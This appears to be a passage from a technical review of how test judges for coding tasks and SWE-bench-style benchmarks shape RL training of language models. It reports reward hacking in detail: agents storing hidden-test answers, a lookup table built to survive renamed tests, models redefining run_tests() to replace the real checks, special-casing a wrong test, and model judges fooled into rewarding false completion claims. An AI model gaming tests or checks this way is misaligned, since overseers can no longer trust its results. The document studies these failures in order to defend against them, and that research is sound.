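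Sealing the environment may not remove the habit of searching either. A search that finds nothing takes little time and barely changes the chance of success, so attempts with and without one should have similar advantages, and training would do little to make searches rarer.

### Secrecy as a budget

A judge's verdicts can also reveal its tests. A plain pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, so $k$ verdicts can distinguish at most $2^k$ possibilities. If the judge reports how many of $n$ tests a program passed, each verdict can carry up to $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, and if it reports every result separately, up to $n$ bits. For 98 tests, the average in the largest version of CodeContests+, the limits for these three kinds of verdict are 1, 6.6 and 98 bits.

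Suppose a problem has ten hidden tests with yes-or-no answers. A contestant who has learned the inputs but cannot solve the problem submits programs with stored answers. The first program answers "yes" on all ten tests.

| What the judge reports | Submissions that always suffice |
|---|---|
| The result of each test | 2 |
| The first test that failed | 11 |
| The number of tests passed | 11 |
| Only pass or fail | 1,024 |

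If the judge reports a result for each test, the first submission reveals all ten answers. If it reports only the first failed test, each wrong submission lets the contestant correct one answer. If it reports only whether the whole submission passed, the contestant may have to try every combination of answers.

Contests keep this budget small by revealing little in each verdict and by limiting or penalising submissions. The IOI's limit of 50 submissions, for example, rules out a search through 1,024 combinations.

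Training has no such limits. In the run by Li and colleagues described earlier, each problem received about 220 verdicts, which could carry up to 220 bits. They actually carried less, and much of that information was about the programs rather than the tests. A policy also cannot plan a search across training steps, because its input does not include its earlier verdicts. But each step makes programs that passed more likely, so information about the tests gradually builds up in the model.

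Detailed feedback within a single attempt is a more immediate danger, because an agent can read it and try again. Zarov and colleagues found that 60 environments returned some form of the reference to the model, most often in feedback. One listed the name and result of every hidden test after each failed submission. Their environments now report only correctness, scores and counts. Judging by the table, counts still reveal a lot if an agent can submit many times. This is another argument against partial credit, which reveals the number of tests passed.

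Hiding tests does little good if the answers are easy to guess. In another of Zarov and colleagues' environments, agents had to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Printing "error" every time scored 75% as much as the best honest attempt, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score. A pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for repeating one answer as long as at least one test has a different answer. Zarov and colleagues kept graded scores but based some of them on Youden's index, the $J$ from earlier, which is zero for any constant answer.

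### New tests at every visit

A judge can restore secrecy by replacing its tests. CodeContests+ includes its test generators, so a training system can run them with new random seeds each time it returns to a problem. A program that looks up stored answers will then fail almost at once.

Generating new tests each time training returns to a problem also keeps the policy from relying on an ordinary bug that a fixed set of tests happens to miss. A program that fails on 1% of the inputs a generator produces passes 50 random tests with probability $0.99^{50}$, or about 60.5%. If the same 50 tests are reused, there is about a 60.5% chance that they all miss the bug, in which case the program passes every time. With 50 new tests each time, the program passes only about 60.5% of the time, so a correct program, which always passes, has an advantage.

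But a new seed changes only the numbers in a test, not the kind of test. The uniform generator for the run-sum problem makes all-negative lists so rarely that a judge drawing 98 new lists per visit would catch the zero-start program about once in 2,000 visits. A generator command that always makes all-negative lists would catch it every time, with or without new seeds. New random tests therefore cannot replace the permanent tests that come from contest hacks.

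New tests make results harder to compare. All the programs in a group must be run on the same tests, or their advantages will partly depend on which tests each one happened to get. Pass rates from different stages of training also come from different tests, so a developer needs a fixed set to measure progress. Recording the seeds lets the developer recreate a disputed test.

The extra computing time is modest if the whole group shares one new set. Running 16 programs on 98 tests takes 1,568 runs. Making the tests takes 98 runs each of the generator, the validator and the reference solution, or 294 in all, which would add 19% to the computing time if every run took equally long. A separate set for each program would add 4,704 runs, bringing the total to four times the original 1,568. No person can review tests that the system creates during training, so the validator and the reference solution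 have to be reliable.

An easier method is to disguise the old tests, as Helff and colleagues did when they renamed the trains. Zarov and colleagues found a case where this failed. Agents had to write a C compiler, and the test programs were visible by design. One agent used an existing compiler in the container to work out the results for the test programs, then stored them in a table. The judge tested submissions on copies with new names and spacing, but the agent had written the table lookup to disregard both. The table matched all 518 altered programs, and the submission scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Deeper rewrites, such as adding redundant brackets, made the lookup fail 98.6% of the time, but the researchers call newly generated programs the complete fix.

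New tests are a complete fix only for stored answers. Another agent wrote a compiler that called the existing compiler to do the compiling. That trick would work on any new test too, so the judge had to block it separately.

### Preventing cheating or detecting it

Hidden tests did poorly at catching cheating in one study. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three coding agents 154 hard contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder that held the tests and the test script, and it could edit both. The researchers withheld 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agents. They also asked language models to judge whether each solution was a reward hack, and reviewed the suspicious cases by hand.

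Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, and three were heuristics, such as a program that solves small inputs properly and prints 0 for large ones. The other four were honest attempts, three of them too slow and one with a missed edge case. Three more heuristics passed every hidden test as well. On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-5 as a judge caught every reward hack that the researchers knew of and raised one false alarm. Hidden tests therefore added little beyond the judge, though the sample had only 12 reward hacks and the researchers did not check every solution by hand.

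This counts against using hidden tests to detect cheating, but a judge only has to decide whether a program solves the problem. A training judge should reject the four honest failures, which were false alarms for a detector, because those programs were wrong or too slow. On the problems with clear requirements, no program with stored answers passed the hidden tests, so requiring programs to pass them would have kept this cheating from earning any reward. The three heuristics that passed show that the tests were not thorough enough.

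The other nine problems had faulty tests, such as ones that accepted only one of many right answers. On these problems, the agents stored answers in 9 of 27 attempts, compared with 4 of 435 on the clear problems. A missing checker can therefore encourage cheating as well as cause correct programs to fail.

Gabor and colleagues tested finished models, which had no chance to learn from the hidden tests. When a model is trained with a reward that depends on those tests, each verdict reveals something about them. A model acting as judge has the same weakness. *CoHARL* (2026) reports a pilot run in which the reward combined tests with a judge's opinion, and false claims of completion rose from 31% to 78% within ten steps. In MACO-RL's office tasks, a lenient model judge gave full reward to an attempt in which the system had rejected 90 malformed commands. Two steps later, all 256 office attempts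 in the batch contained such errors.

The system in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a model judge a safer role. Hidden tests run first in a separate environment, and the judge then examines only the submissions that pass and can cancel their reward. A program that fails the tests gets no reward, even if it would have fooled the judge. A policy could still learn to disguise a shortcut that passes the tests, so it would be sensible to keep some tests and a second judge out of the reward and use them only to detect such shortcuts.

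## Which contest practices carry over to software repositories

Developers also train models to repair and extend existing software. The model gets a copy of a project's code, called a repository, and a written report of a problem, and must change the code to solve it. A judge still runs tests and returns a pass or a fail. But a contest judge's reliability depends largely on a precise problem statement, which these tasks don't have.

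### A task taken from a project's history

Most repository tasks follow the pattern of SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task starts from an issue, which is a public bug report or request, and the change that later resolved it. The model receives the issue and the code from before that change, but not the tests, and writes a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. Some of the tests failed before the original fix and passed after it. The rest passed both times and check that the patch breaks nothing else. The original fix, usually called the gold patch, is the reference solution. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

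Suppose a project has a function, `largest_run`, with the same bug as the zero-start program. According to the issue, it returns 0 for the list −3, −1, −2 and should return −1. The developer who fixed this also made the function raise an error for an empty list, and wrote a test for each change. A patch that fixes the bug but returns 0 for an empty list would fail the second test, although it resolves the issue as written. The issue also gives no limits on list length or running time, so nobody can say whether a slow patch is wrong.

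Software also does more than return an answer. Cookiecutter, a tool that creates project folders from templates, had a bug that deleted a user's existing files when a script failed partway through. A test for this bug has to create a folder, make the script fail and check which files remain. Other tests depend on the contents of a database or a reply from a website.

### Validators

A contest validator compares each input with the limits in the problem statement. A repository issue states no such limits, so a validator has nothing to check. Instead, someone has to decide whether the issue or the project's existing behavior requires the result that a test checks for.

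In a software repository, it can be hard to settle which inputs a patch must handle. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests to SWE-bench Verified to catch wrong patches. In one task, Django, a framework for building websites, had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The gold patch converts the password to text first, but the original test used a password that was already text. A new test with a number as the password rejected 25 patches that had passed. In a contest, the problem statement would specify whether a password could be a number. The gold patch suggests that the Django developers wanted to allow it, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, does not mention it.

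The nearest substitute for a validator is a rule about what a test may require. *Arctic-SWE* had a language model strengthen weak tests, but every new check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour. This rule barred tests of private helper functions or wording found only in the gold patch. For `largest_run`, it would allow more tests with all-negative lists, but would allow a test with the empty list only if the project already documented the expected result. The rule is less consistent than a validator because two careful readers can disagree about what follows from an issue.

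Another option is to repair the issue instead of the tests. The cookiecutter issue mentioned only failing scripts, but two of the three deciding tests also required the tool to keep the files after a different kind of failure. A patch that did only what the issue described passed one test and earned no reward. An auditing model therefore rewrote the issue to cover any failure after the tool has started on the folder, and it made similar repairs to 1,232 other tasks. This is appropriate only when the missing requirement matters to users. If a test requires an internal detail of the gold patch, adding that detail to the issue would turn the task into copying the patch.

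### Reference solutions

A contest's reference solution computes the right answer for any valid input, so setters can add a test just by adding an input. A gold patch is less useful because, for most repository tests, someone has to write the expected result by hand. Running the test on the gold patch only shows whether the patch produces that result.

A bug also usually has only one gold patch, because a project fixes each bug once. Contest setters can compare several solutions, including a slow and simple one, but an issue rarely defines the right behaviour well enough for anyone to write a second solution that could settle a dispute.

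Gold patches can also be wrong. In 1,652 of the 21,099 training tasks that *Arctic-SWE* examined, the gold patch failed the tests meant to define success. Of the 17,861 tasks that passed this and other checks, the auditing model rejected 926 because the gold patch did not fully fix the issue.

A gold patch can also fix more than the issue describes. OpenAI gives an example from SymPy, a mathematics library, in which the original patch fixed three problems in one function. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described problem correctly and still failed.

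### Checkers

Almost every repository task has many correct patches, so repositories need checkers even more than contests do. Yet the tests often accept only patches that resemble the original fix. In a task from Pylint, a tool that looks for mistakes in Python code, the tests import a new function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails before any test of its behaviour runs. A contest judge would make the same error by accepting only the jury's topological order when other orders are also valid.

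OpenAI studied such faults in February 2026, when it announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had what OpenAI calls narrow tests, which required particular implementation details. Another 18.8% had tests that checked for functions the description left out, as in the SymPy task, and 5.1% had other faults.

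The 59.4% is therefore the share of faulty tasks among the 138 that the engineers audited. They did not review the other 362 tasks in the benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks they found make up 16.4% of all 500. The choice of tasks also affected which faults the engineers could find. Tests that reject correct patches make a task look hard, so the task is likely to be among those that o3 failed. The audit would mostly have missed tests that accept wrong patches, because they make a task look easy.

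Narrow tests can also reward memorization. One Django task requires an `edit_only` parameter that the issue does not specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that a later version had added this parameter. Having seen the project's later code can help a model pass a test that it might fail if it worked only from the issue. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

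A contest checker works because the problem statement defines which outputs are acceptable. No general program can decide whether any given patch resolves an issue, but tests can at least use the software as its users do. One issue in *Arctic-SWE* reported that a command's help text left out an option. The test called an internal function and required it to return the text, so it failed a patch that correctly printed the option on the screen. A test that ran the help command and searched its output for the option would accept both kinds of patch.

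Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* goes further by using an AI agent that follows expert-designed instructions to write tests tailored to each submitted solution. Such an agent could find the name of a patch's new function and test it under that name. This is the closest counterpart to a checker, but a language model now influences the verdict, and patches in the same training group are no longer run against the same tests.

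### Contest hacks

In a repository, an attacker has to write the expected result as well as the input, and may get that result wrong. Researchers therefore usually first write a wrong patch that passes the existing tests, which reveals a gap in them, and then write a test that rejects the patch.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write patches for each task that were meant to change the software's behaviour wrongly and still pass, then ran each patch against the project's own tests. On SWE-bench Verified, at least one wrong patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks, or 28.6%. Nine of those tasks had a wrong patch pass in the first round of attempts, and the other five in later rounds, when the model could learn from earlier failures. On R2E-Gym, a training collection, the model had one attempt per task and succeeded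 on 4 of 16 usable tasks.

These samples are small, with standard 95% confidence intervals of about 18% to 42% for the first rate and 10% to 50% for the second. The 49 tasks also came from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Django and the astronomy library Astropy, so the rate may not hold for the other ten. A stronger attacker, or several different ones, would probably have found more weak tasks. However, some tasks may have been wrongly counted as weak, because a task counted if any of these patches passed its tests, without a separate run to prove that the patch was wrong.

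Rajan then compared how 134 model submissions to SWE-bench Verified had done on the 14 weak tasks and the other 35. Among tasks that engineers had rated as similarly difficult, success rates were on average 14.1 percentage points higher on the weak tasks, and 123 of the submissions did better on them. Without adjusting for difficulty, the average gap was 25.6 points.

Wrong patches that pass would produce such a gap, but the gap does not show that any particular passing patch was wrong. The weak tasks are those for which a model wrote a passing patch, so they may also be easier for models in ways that the engineers' ratings missed. The reported confidence interval of 11.8 to 16.5 points is also too narrow, because it treats the 134 submissions as separate experiments although they all attempted the same 49 tasks. Only 14 of those tasks are weak, so one unusually easy task could raise every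 submission's average on them by up to 7 points.

### Checking new tests on the gold patch

Rajan also tried to repair 11 tasks with low quality scores. In an early version, a language model wrote tests to catch the wrong patches, and a model judge read each test to assess whether it would work. By the judge's assessment, this repaired 10 of the 11 tasks. But when Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, only one worked as intended. Six failed on the gold patch, and the test software could not run the eighth. One of the six was for a Django function that converts special characters into codes for use in web pages, but it checked for the reverse conversion.

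The repaired procedure has a gate that works like this:

1. The model writes a test meant to catch a wrong patch.
2. The system applies the gold patch and runs the new test. If the test fails, the system discards it and asks for another.
3. If the test passes, the judge votes three times on whether it would catch the wrong patch.
4. The process repeats for up to three rounds, until the approved tests cover every wrong patch for the task.

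The gate reached a verdict on 105 tests and rejected 65 of them (61.9%). The judge did not review those 65 and might have caught some of them, but it had approved all six faulty tests in the earlier check. With the gate and retries, 9 of the 11 tasks counted as repaired. Only 3 would have counted if the gate had been applied to the earlier tests without retries. The wording of the retry request made no difference, since a plain request for more tests also led to 9 repairs.

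The gate checks only that the gold patch passes. A contest hack must also make its target fail, but here a new test never runs on the wrong patch. The system relies on the model judge's opinion instead, although running the test would settle the matter. *Arctic-SWE* later added such a check, which accepts new tests only if a wrong patch passes the old tests and fails the new ones. In one case, the wrong patch searched folders only for files with two common endings and ignored the user's settings. It passed the original tests but failed three of the new ones. The researchers had tried this check on only 20 tasks. They had strengthened 4,909 with their basic procedure, which requires the gold patch to pass and the unrepaired code to fail.

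### Strengthening a whole benchmark

A test that passes on the gold patch can still reject other correct patches, for example by requiring the name `get_annotation`. Yu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem while strengthening the tests for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Their system writes tests for the issue, uses a language model to remove details specific to the gold patch from them, and adds tests for related code that no test covers yet. It then generates variants of the gold patch, and three language models vote on whether each is still correct. The system writes a new test if a wrong variant passes, and loosens the test responsible if a correct variant fails. The wrong variants are plausible mistakes written by a model, whereas a traditional mutation tool would change single operators.

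The 30 highest-scoring coding agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%, including at least one patch on 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place. The initial new tests caught wrong patches on 190 tasks. The search for unexecuted code raised that only to 198, and the variants raised it to 251.

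Even with these precautions, people who inspected the tests found that those for 53 tasks still required details of the gold patch. The 19.8% was measured after they corrected these tests, and leaving out the 53 tasks lowers it to 15.2%. Yu and colleagues call 53 in 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but it is a share of tasks. The TPR can't be calculated from it without knowing how many correct patches the tests would reject. The researchers also examined 100 of the rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors, 35 as incomplete fixes, and the rest in smaller groups, which supports the view that most of the rejections were right.

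The auditing model in *Arctic-SWE* looks for both faults from the start. It writes a plausible wrong patch using only the issue and a correct patch that works differently from the gold patch, then runs both through the training judge. The tests are too loose if the wrong patch passes and too strict if the correct one fails. In one image-processing task, the only deciding test called a function that should invert a black-and-white image but never checked the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged earned full reward.

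The table shows how much the results depend on what an audit looks for.

| Audit | Tasks | Tests too loose | Tests too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajan | 49 from SWE-bench Verified | 28.6% | Not examined |
| Rajan | 16 from R2E-Gym | 25.0% | Not examined |
| *Arctic-SWE* | 17,861 for training | 30.0% | 17.6% |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 often failed | Not reported | 54.3% |

Rajan cites OpenAI's results as support for the finding that benchmarks accept wrong patches, but those results mostly count correct patches that the tests reject. They still support a general distrust of the tests. The two faults need different repairs, because adding tests can stop a benchmark from accepting wrong patches but makes the rejection of correct ones worse.

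### Isolation

Isolation carries over with the fewest changes, because keeping answers away from a program does not require defining correctness. The main addition is removing later fixes from the version history. But some repository tests need the network access that isolation removes. Of the 17 SWE-bench Verified tasks that *Arctic-SWE* left out, nine have tests that contact outside websites. Contest setters avoid this conflict because they write each problem to run in a sandbox. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of benchmark results, also leaves out some tasks, using only the 484 that its researchers could validate on their own machines.

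### After SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of harder tasks. Its publisher, Scale Labs, lists 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, with 731 of the tasks public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed faults in 200 of these, and a separate team of engineers confirmed 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task that asked for one space while its hidden test expected two. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable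 because of ambiguities or narrow tests.

Loose tests were less often the main fault in the audit. The engineers chose them for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents for 4.1%. They may be more common than that, because when Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points. The drop was slightly larger than on SWE-bench Verified, so harder tasks evidently do not come with better tests.

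No single benchmark had replaced the two by late 2026. OpenAI named no successor but called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. Such benchmarks would bring repository tasks closer to contest problems, whose authors prepare the statement, tests and reference solution together. Researchers still use the old benchmarks. Epoch AI reports results on SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed", and *Arctic-SWE* used both.

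In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. Training sets could include similar records, but keeping only clean tasks means discarding many. Of the 17,861 tasks that *Arctic-SWE* audited, only 7,500 had an issue, tests and a gold patch that agreed, even after a model had rewritten some of the issues.

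## Whether a stricter judge trains a better model

Better tests could improve training in two ways. The model could become a better programmer, because more of its rewards go to correct programs. It could also become less inclined to reward hack, because fewer shortcuts earn a reward. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model that never cheats may still be a poor programmer, and one that solves more benchmark problems may still tamper with a judge whenever it can.

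### Five comparisons of coding ability

Five teams have trained the same model by RL with different test sets and then measured how many benchmark problems it solved. Earlier sections describe the test sets used by four of the teams. For *Themis*, the fifth team (Ye, Liu and colleagues) had language models write a validator and a test generator for each problem in TACO. They wanted to reduce both ordinary false accepts and "slow positives", their name for correct but inefficient programs that pass.

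The table shows how often single attempts succeeded. LiveCodeBench is a benchmark of recent contest problems, and DAPO is a version of GRPO that skips groups whose programs all pass or all fail.

| Study | Tests compared | Model and method | Benchmark | Before RL | Weaker tests | Stronger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | CodeContests, CodeContests+ | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO | LiveCodeBench, medium | – | 78.6% | 81.2% |
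| Wang and colleagues | CodeContests, CodeContests+ | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO | LiveCodeBench, hard | – | 32.9% | 34.0% |
| He and colleagues | TACO, HARDTESTS | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 105 LiveCodeBench problems | 38.5% | 37.0% | 39.4% |
| *CodeHacker* | CodeContests+ without and with contest hacks | Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 287 LiveCodeBench problems | 42.5% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| Ruan and colleagues | First and last rounds of EvolveCoder | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | Average over four benchmarks | 44.8% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
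| Ye and colleagues | TACO, Themis | Four Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, GRPO | Average over three benchmarks | 41.1–57.2% | 52.7–57.9% | 53.9–59.4% |

Models trained with the stronger tests scored higher every time, usually by one to three points. Agreement between five teams is better evidence than any one result, although researchers are less likely to publish a new test set that made no difference.

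Each result is fragile on its own. The gap that He and colleagues found amounts to fewer than three of the 105 problems. Compared with the model before RL, the HARDTESTS run gained about one problem and the TACO run lost between one and two. The gap was wider when the model had ten attempts at each problem: it solved 68 after training with HARDTESTS, 60 after training with TACO and 59 before either. In both runs, the researchers tested the version of the model with the best validation reward in the first 100 steps. If each run's own tests produced that reward, the weaker tests may also have led the researchers to evaluate a worse version.

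Another of their experiments suggests how large the noise is. They trained Qwen3-4B to imitate programs it had written itself, one for each of 4,989 problems. Single attempts then succeeded 36.0% of the time when all the programs were correct and 34.0% when all were wrong. Training on a random mixture should have given a result between the two, but it gave 32.75%. Evidently, differences of a point or more can arise in this set-up that have nothing to do with the quality of the verdicts.

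The percentages in *CodeHacker* correspond to 126 problems solved after training with the CodeContests+ tests and 134 after training with the strengthened tests, up from 122 before training. The figures for each difficulty level match whole numbers of problems, which suggests one attempt per problem. Suppose the two trained models disagreed on 40 problems, with one solving 24 of them and the other 16. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen more than a quarter of the time. Five of the eight extra problems solved with the strengthened tests were of medium difficulty, where the model trained with the CodeContests+ tests did worse than before RL.

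Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 responses to each problem, which removes much of this sampling noise. Averaging does not remove the variation between training runs, and all five comparisons use a single reported run for each model and test set.

Two of the studies come close to repeating their experiments. Ye and colleagues found gains of 0.8 to 1.8 points over the original TACO tests for all four of their models. (Their table gives one average as 56.7, but the scores beside it average 53.9.) If the tests made no difference, four gains out of four would happen by chance one time in 16. Ruan and colleagues trained a model on the tests from each stage of EvolveCoder, and the average score rose from 46.6 to 47.2, 48.5 and 49.0. No benchmark score fell from one stage to the next, which would be unlikely if the differences were only noise.

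Ruan and colleagues also report a larger gain of 4.2 points, but that compares the final model with the model before RL. The first-round tests alone brought 1.8 points, which leaves at most 2.4 for the later rounds. Some of that may come from extra training problems, since their number grew by 15% between the first round and the last.

### Stricter tests or fairer ones

A test set can improve by rejecting more wrong programs or by accepting more correct ones. Only the first makes the judge stricter, and most of these comparisons changed both.

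The CodeContests+ result is mainly evidence that a fairer judge helps training. In *AutoCode*'s comparison, CodeContests+ failed fewer correct programs than CodeContests but accepted slightly more wrong ones. A model trained with CodeContests+ probably did better because more of its correct programs earned reward and more problems had both passes and failures to learn from.

It is also unclear whether the two models trained on the same problems. Wang and colleagues describe using the same problems for both in one passage, but in another they describe comparing the original CodeContests with a subset of CodeContests+ in which the TPR and TNR are both at least 90%. If the second description is right, some of the gain may come from leaving out bad problems, which a developer could do without writing new tests.

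HARDTESTS and TACO allow a cleaner comparison because He and colleagues used the same problems, about 5,000 of them, and the same training setup for both. But HARDTESTS accepts more correct programs as well as fewer wrong ones written by models, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The Themis comparison has both difficulties. Its tests caught 94.7% of a set of deliberately flawed programs, compared with 89.3% for the original tests, but the researchers also lost some problems during data cleaning and others when attempts to write tests failed.

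*CodeHacker* comes closest to testing strictness alone, because its contest hacks and repairs raised the share of wrong programs that CodeContests+ rejects (TNR) and left the share of correct programs it accepts (TPR) almost unchanged. The most direct evidence that rejecting wrong programs trains a better model is therefore a difference of eight problems between two training runs.

The benchmarks also have weak tests, which may hide part of the benefit. Wang and colleagues list LiveCodeBench among the benchmarks without custom checkers, so it can reject some correct programs. If its tests also miss some of the bugs that the weaker training tests missed, a model that learned to write those bugs will get undeserved credit on the benchmark too. This could matter, because CodeHacker's strengthened tests lowered several models' scores on another set of problems by about as much as the training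 gains in the table.

Better tests probably raise coding ability by a point or more for models of up to 32 billion parameters, the largest size in the table. How much of that gain comes from strictness is unknown. The effect could be larger or smaller for the far more capable models that companies now train.

### Reward that rises without ability

None of the five studies measured reward hacking. Their benchmark scores can't substitute for that measurement, because a program that prints stored answers and a genuine attempt with a bug both fail a hidden test.

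Ye and colleagues came closest when they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 artificial programming problems from the KodCode collection. The average reward soon approached 1, but the model's LiveCodeBench score rose only from 15.9% to 16.4%. They attribute this to many false accepts.

However, easy problems would produce the same pattern, because a model that solves nearly every training problem correctly also earns a reward near 1 and has little left to learn from. When the researchers removed problems that had few tests or were too easy, the score after training rose to 17.5%. Adding Themis tests to the filtered problems raised it to 19.4%. The second increase suggests that the tests did matter, but the paper doesn't report how many of the rewarded programs were reward hacks, how many had unintentional bugs and how many were correct.

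### The same loophole, open and closed

*Steering RL Training* measured reward hacking directly. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. The prompt tells the model that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate its program. In one version of the environment, the program can replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name, though the prompt never mentions this loophole. In the other version, defining the function has no effect.

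The researchers also ran the full LeetCode tests every time, but didn't use the result as the reward. They counted a program as a reward hack if it passed its own version of `run_tests()` but failed the real tests. Before training, the model wrote or attempted such programs 0.09% of the time.

With the loophole open, the model discovered it in every run within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model reward hacked on about 79% of the evaluation problems, and it solved another 14% but still replaced the tests. The evaluation used ten other names for the function, so the model had learned more than a single fixed phrase. Some replacement tests did nothing, while others checked only the examples in the problem statement or contained wrong answers that matched the program's own output. With the loophole closed, the reward hacking rate stayed at about 0%.

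The rate depends on details of the setup. When the prompt also explained that the function raises an error if a test fails, the model reward hacked only about 21% of the time, though the researchers tried this version just once.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 400 steps and ten runs per setting, and varied the difficulty of the problems. All ten runs ended in reward hacking on the hardest set, where the model began with a success rate of 20%, compared with six of ten on the easiest set, where it began at 49%. The model also discovered the loophole about 70 steps later on the easiest set, and doubling the length of those runs made little difference.

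The replicator model from earlier predicts this, since a shortcut has less advantage when honest attempts often pass. But with only ten runs of each set, a split at least as uneven as ten and six would occur about 9% of the time even if both sets were equally likely to produce reward hacking. The later discovery is firmer evidence, because that difference was too large to explain by chance.

Discovering the loophole also damaged the model's coding ability, especially on harder problems. The two claims about better tests are connected in this case because training does little to improve a model's problem solving when the model gets its reward by replacing the tests.

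These results make the single runs in the ability studies look less reliable. On the easiest problems, a researcher who trained only one model would have had a 40% chance of concluding that the open loophole was harmless. *Steering RL Training* likewise warns that a single run would often have led to the wrong conclusion.

Both experiments changed how well the judge was protected but not the tests. They are strong evidence that preventing a program from accessing the tests prevents this kind of reward hacking. They don't show what happens when a developer adds an all-negative list or a very long input to a weak test set.

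*Steering RL Training* also tested leaving the loophole open and subtracting reward from every reward hack, identifying the hacks with the real tests. Reward hacking again stayed at about 0%, and these models solved more problems than the ones trained with the loophole closed. The researchers did not expect this and offer only tentative explanations. The method requires a perfect detector of reward hacks, which developers lack in most real cases. A developer who had one could use it as the judge instead.

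### When every rewarded program is correct

A judge with no false accepts might still teach a model to cheat. Researchers showed how this can happen using GPT-4o-mini and short programming tasks. Each prompt contained several tests, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing the wrong one.

The researchers instructed the model to pass the tests by any means, including special-casing, and it special-cased in 28% of its answers. They kept only the honest answers, checking them with another language model and then by hand. They then trained GPT-4o-mini to imitate these answers, but removed the instruction from the prompt. On new tasks of the same kind, the trained model special-cased significantly more often than the baseline, although its training data contained no examples of special-casing. When the researchers kept the instruction in the prompt during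 training, the rate fell.

The reasoning before each program probably explains the effect. Half of the honest answers mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. In one, the model considered adding a condition to get around the wrong test but then wrote the correct program. Training reinforced the whole answer, including the part about getting around the test. The effect also appeared in other OpenAI models trained on the same answers, so it was not just a result of a model learning from its own text.

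The experiment used imitation instead of RL, and the researchers created the effect by removing an instruction that had encouraged cheating. They do not believe this is why leading models reward hack, and they tested it on only one kind of programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. Still, the experiment shows that correct verdicts on programs are not always enough, because training also reinforces what the model wrote before the program, which the verdict does not cover.

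*Steering RL Training* found a similar effect during RL. In one set of runs, the researchers left the loophole open but removed every reward hack before the training step. The rate of reward hacking still rose to 0.9%. Programs that solved the problem and also replaced the tests had stayed in the training data because they were correct, and the model learned from them to replace the tests more often. To prevent this, the judge would have had to reject all programs that touched the tests, even correct ones, and a better test input would not have helped.

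### Is it enough to repair the judge?

The strongest reason to repair the judge before training is that reward hacking may spread beyond programming. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that models that learn to reward hack can become "emergently misaligned", meaning they begin to misbehave in situations unrelated to the original task. If so, a weak judge does more harm than lowering a benchmark score by a few points, which makes it more important to prevent the first reward hacks.

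There may be ways to limit the damage without closing every loophole. *Steering RL Training* reports that the Anthropic researchers prevented the wider misbehaviour by asking for reward hacking in the training prompt, so that the model was following an instruction when it cheated. In the project's own runs, this method only partly protected against reward hacking itself. When the instruction was removed, some models stopped hacking, but others kept doing it almost every time.

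Teaching a model good principles first does not seem to be a substitute either. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b in programming environments with loopholes. They tested it before and after on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, where the tests contradict the problem statement, so a program can pass only by cheating. The model cheated on 3% of these tasks before the training and 38% after it. Models that had first learned a set of written rules, including one against gaming evaluations, also learned to cheat from the same training, even when the researchers kept rewarding them for following the rules during RL.

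However, someone has to find a loophole before they can close it. In the experiments with `run_tests()`, the researchers had planted the loophole themselves and knew how to detect its use. A real training set may have thousands of judges with flaws that nobody has noticed. Wong and colleagues conclude that monitoring is "not a substitute for careful environment design", but careful design may still leave some flaws.

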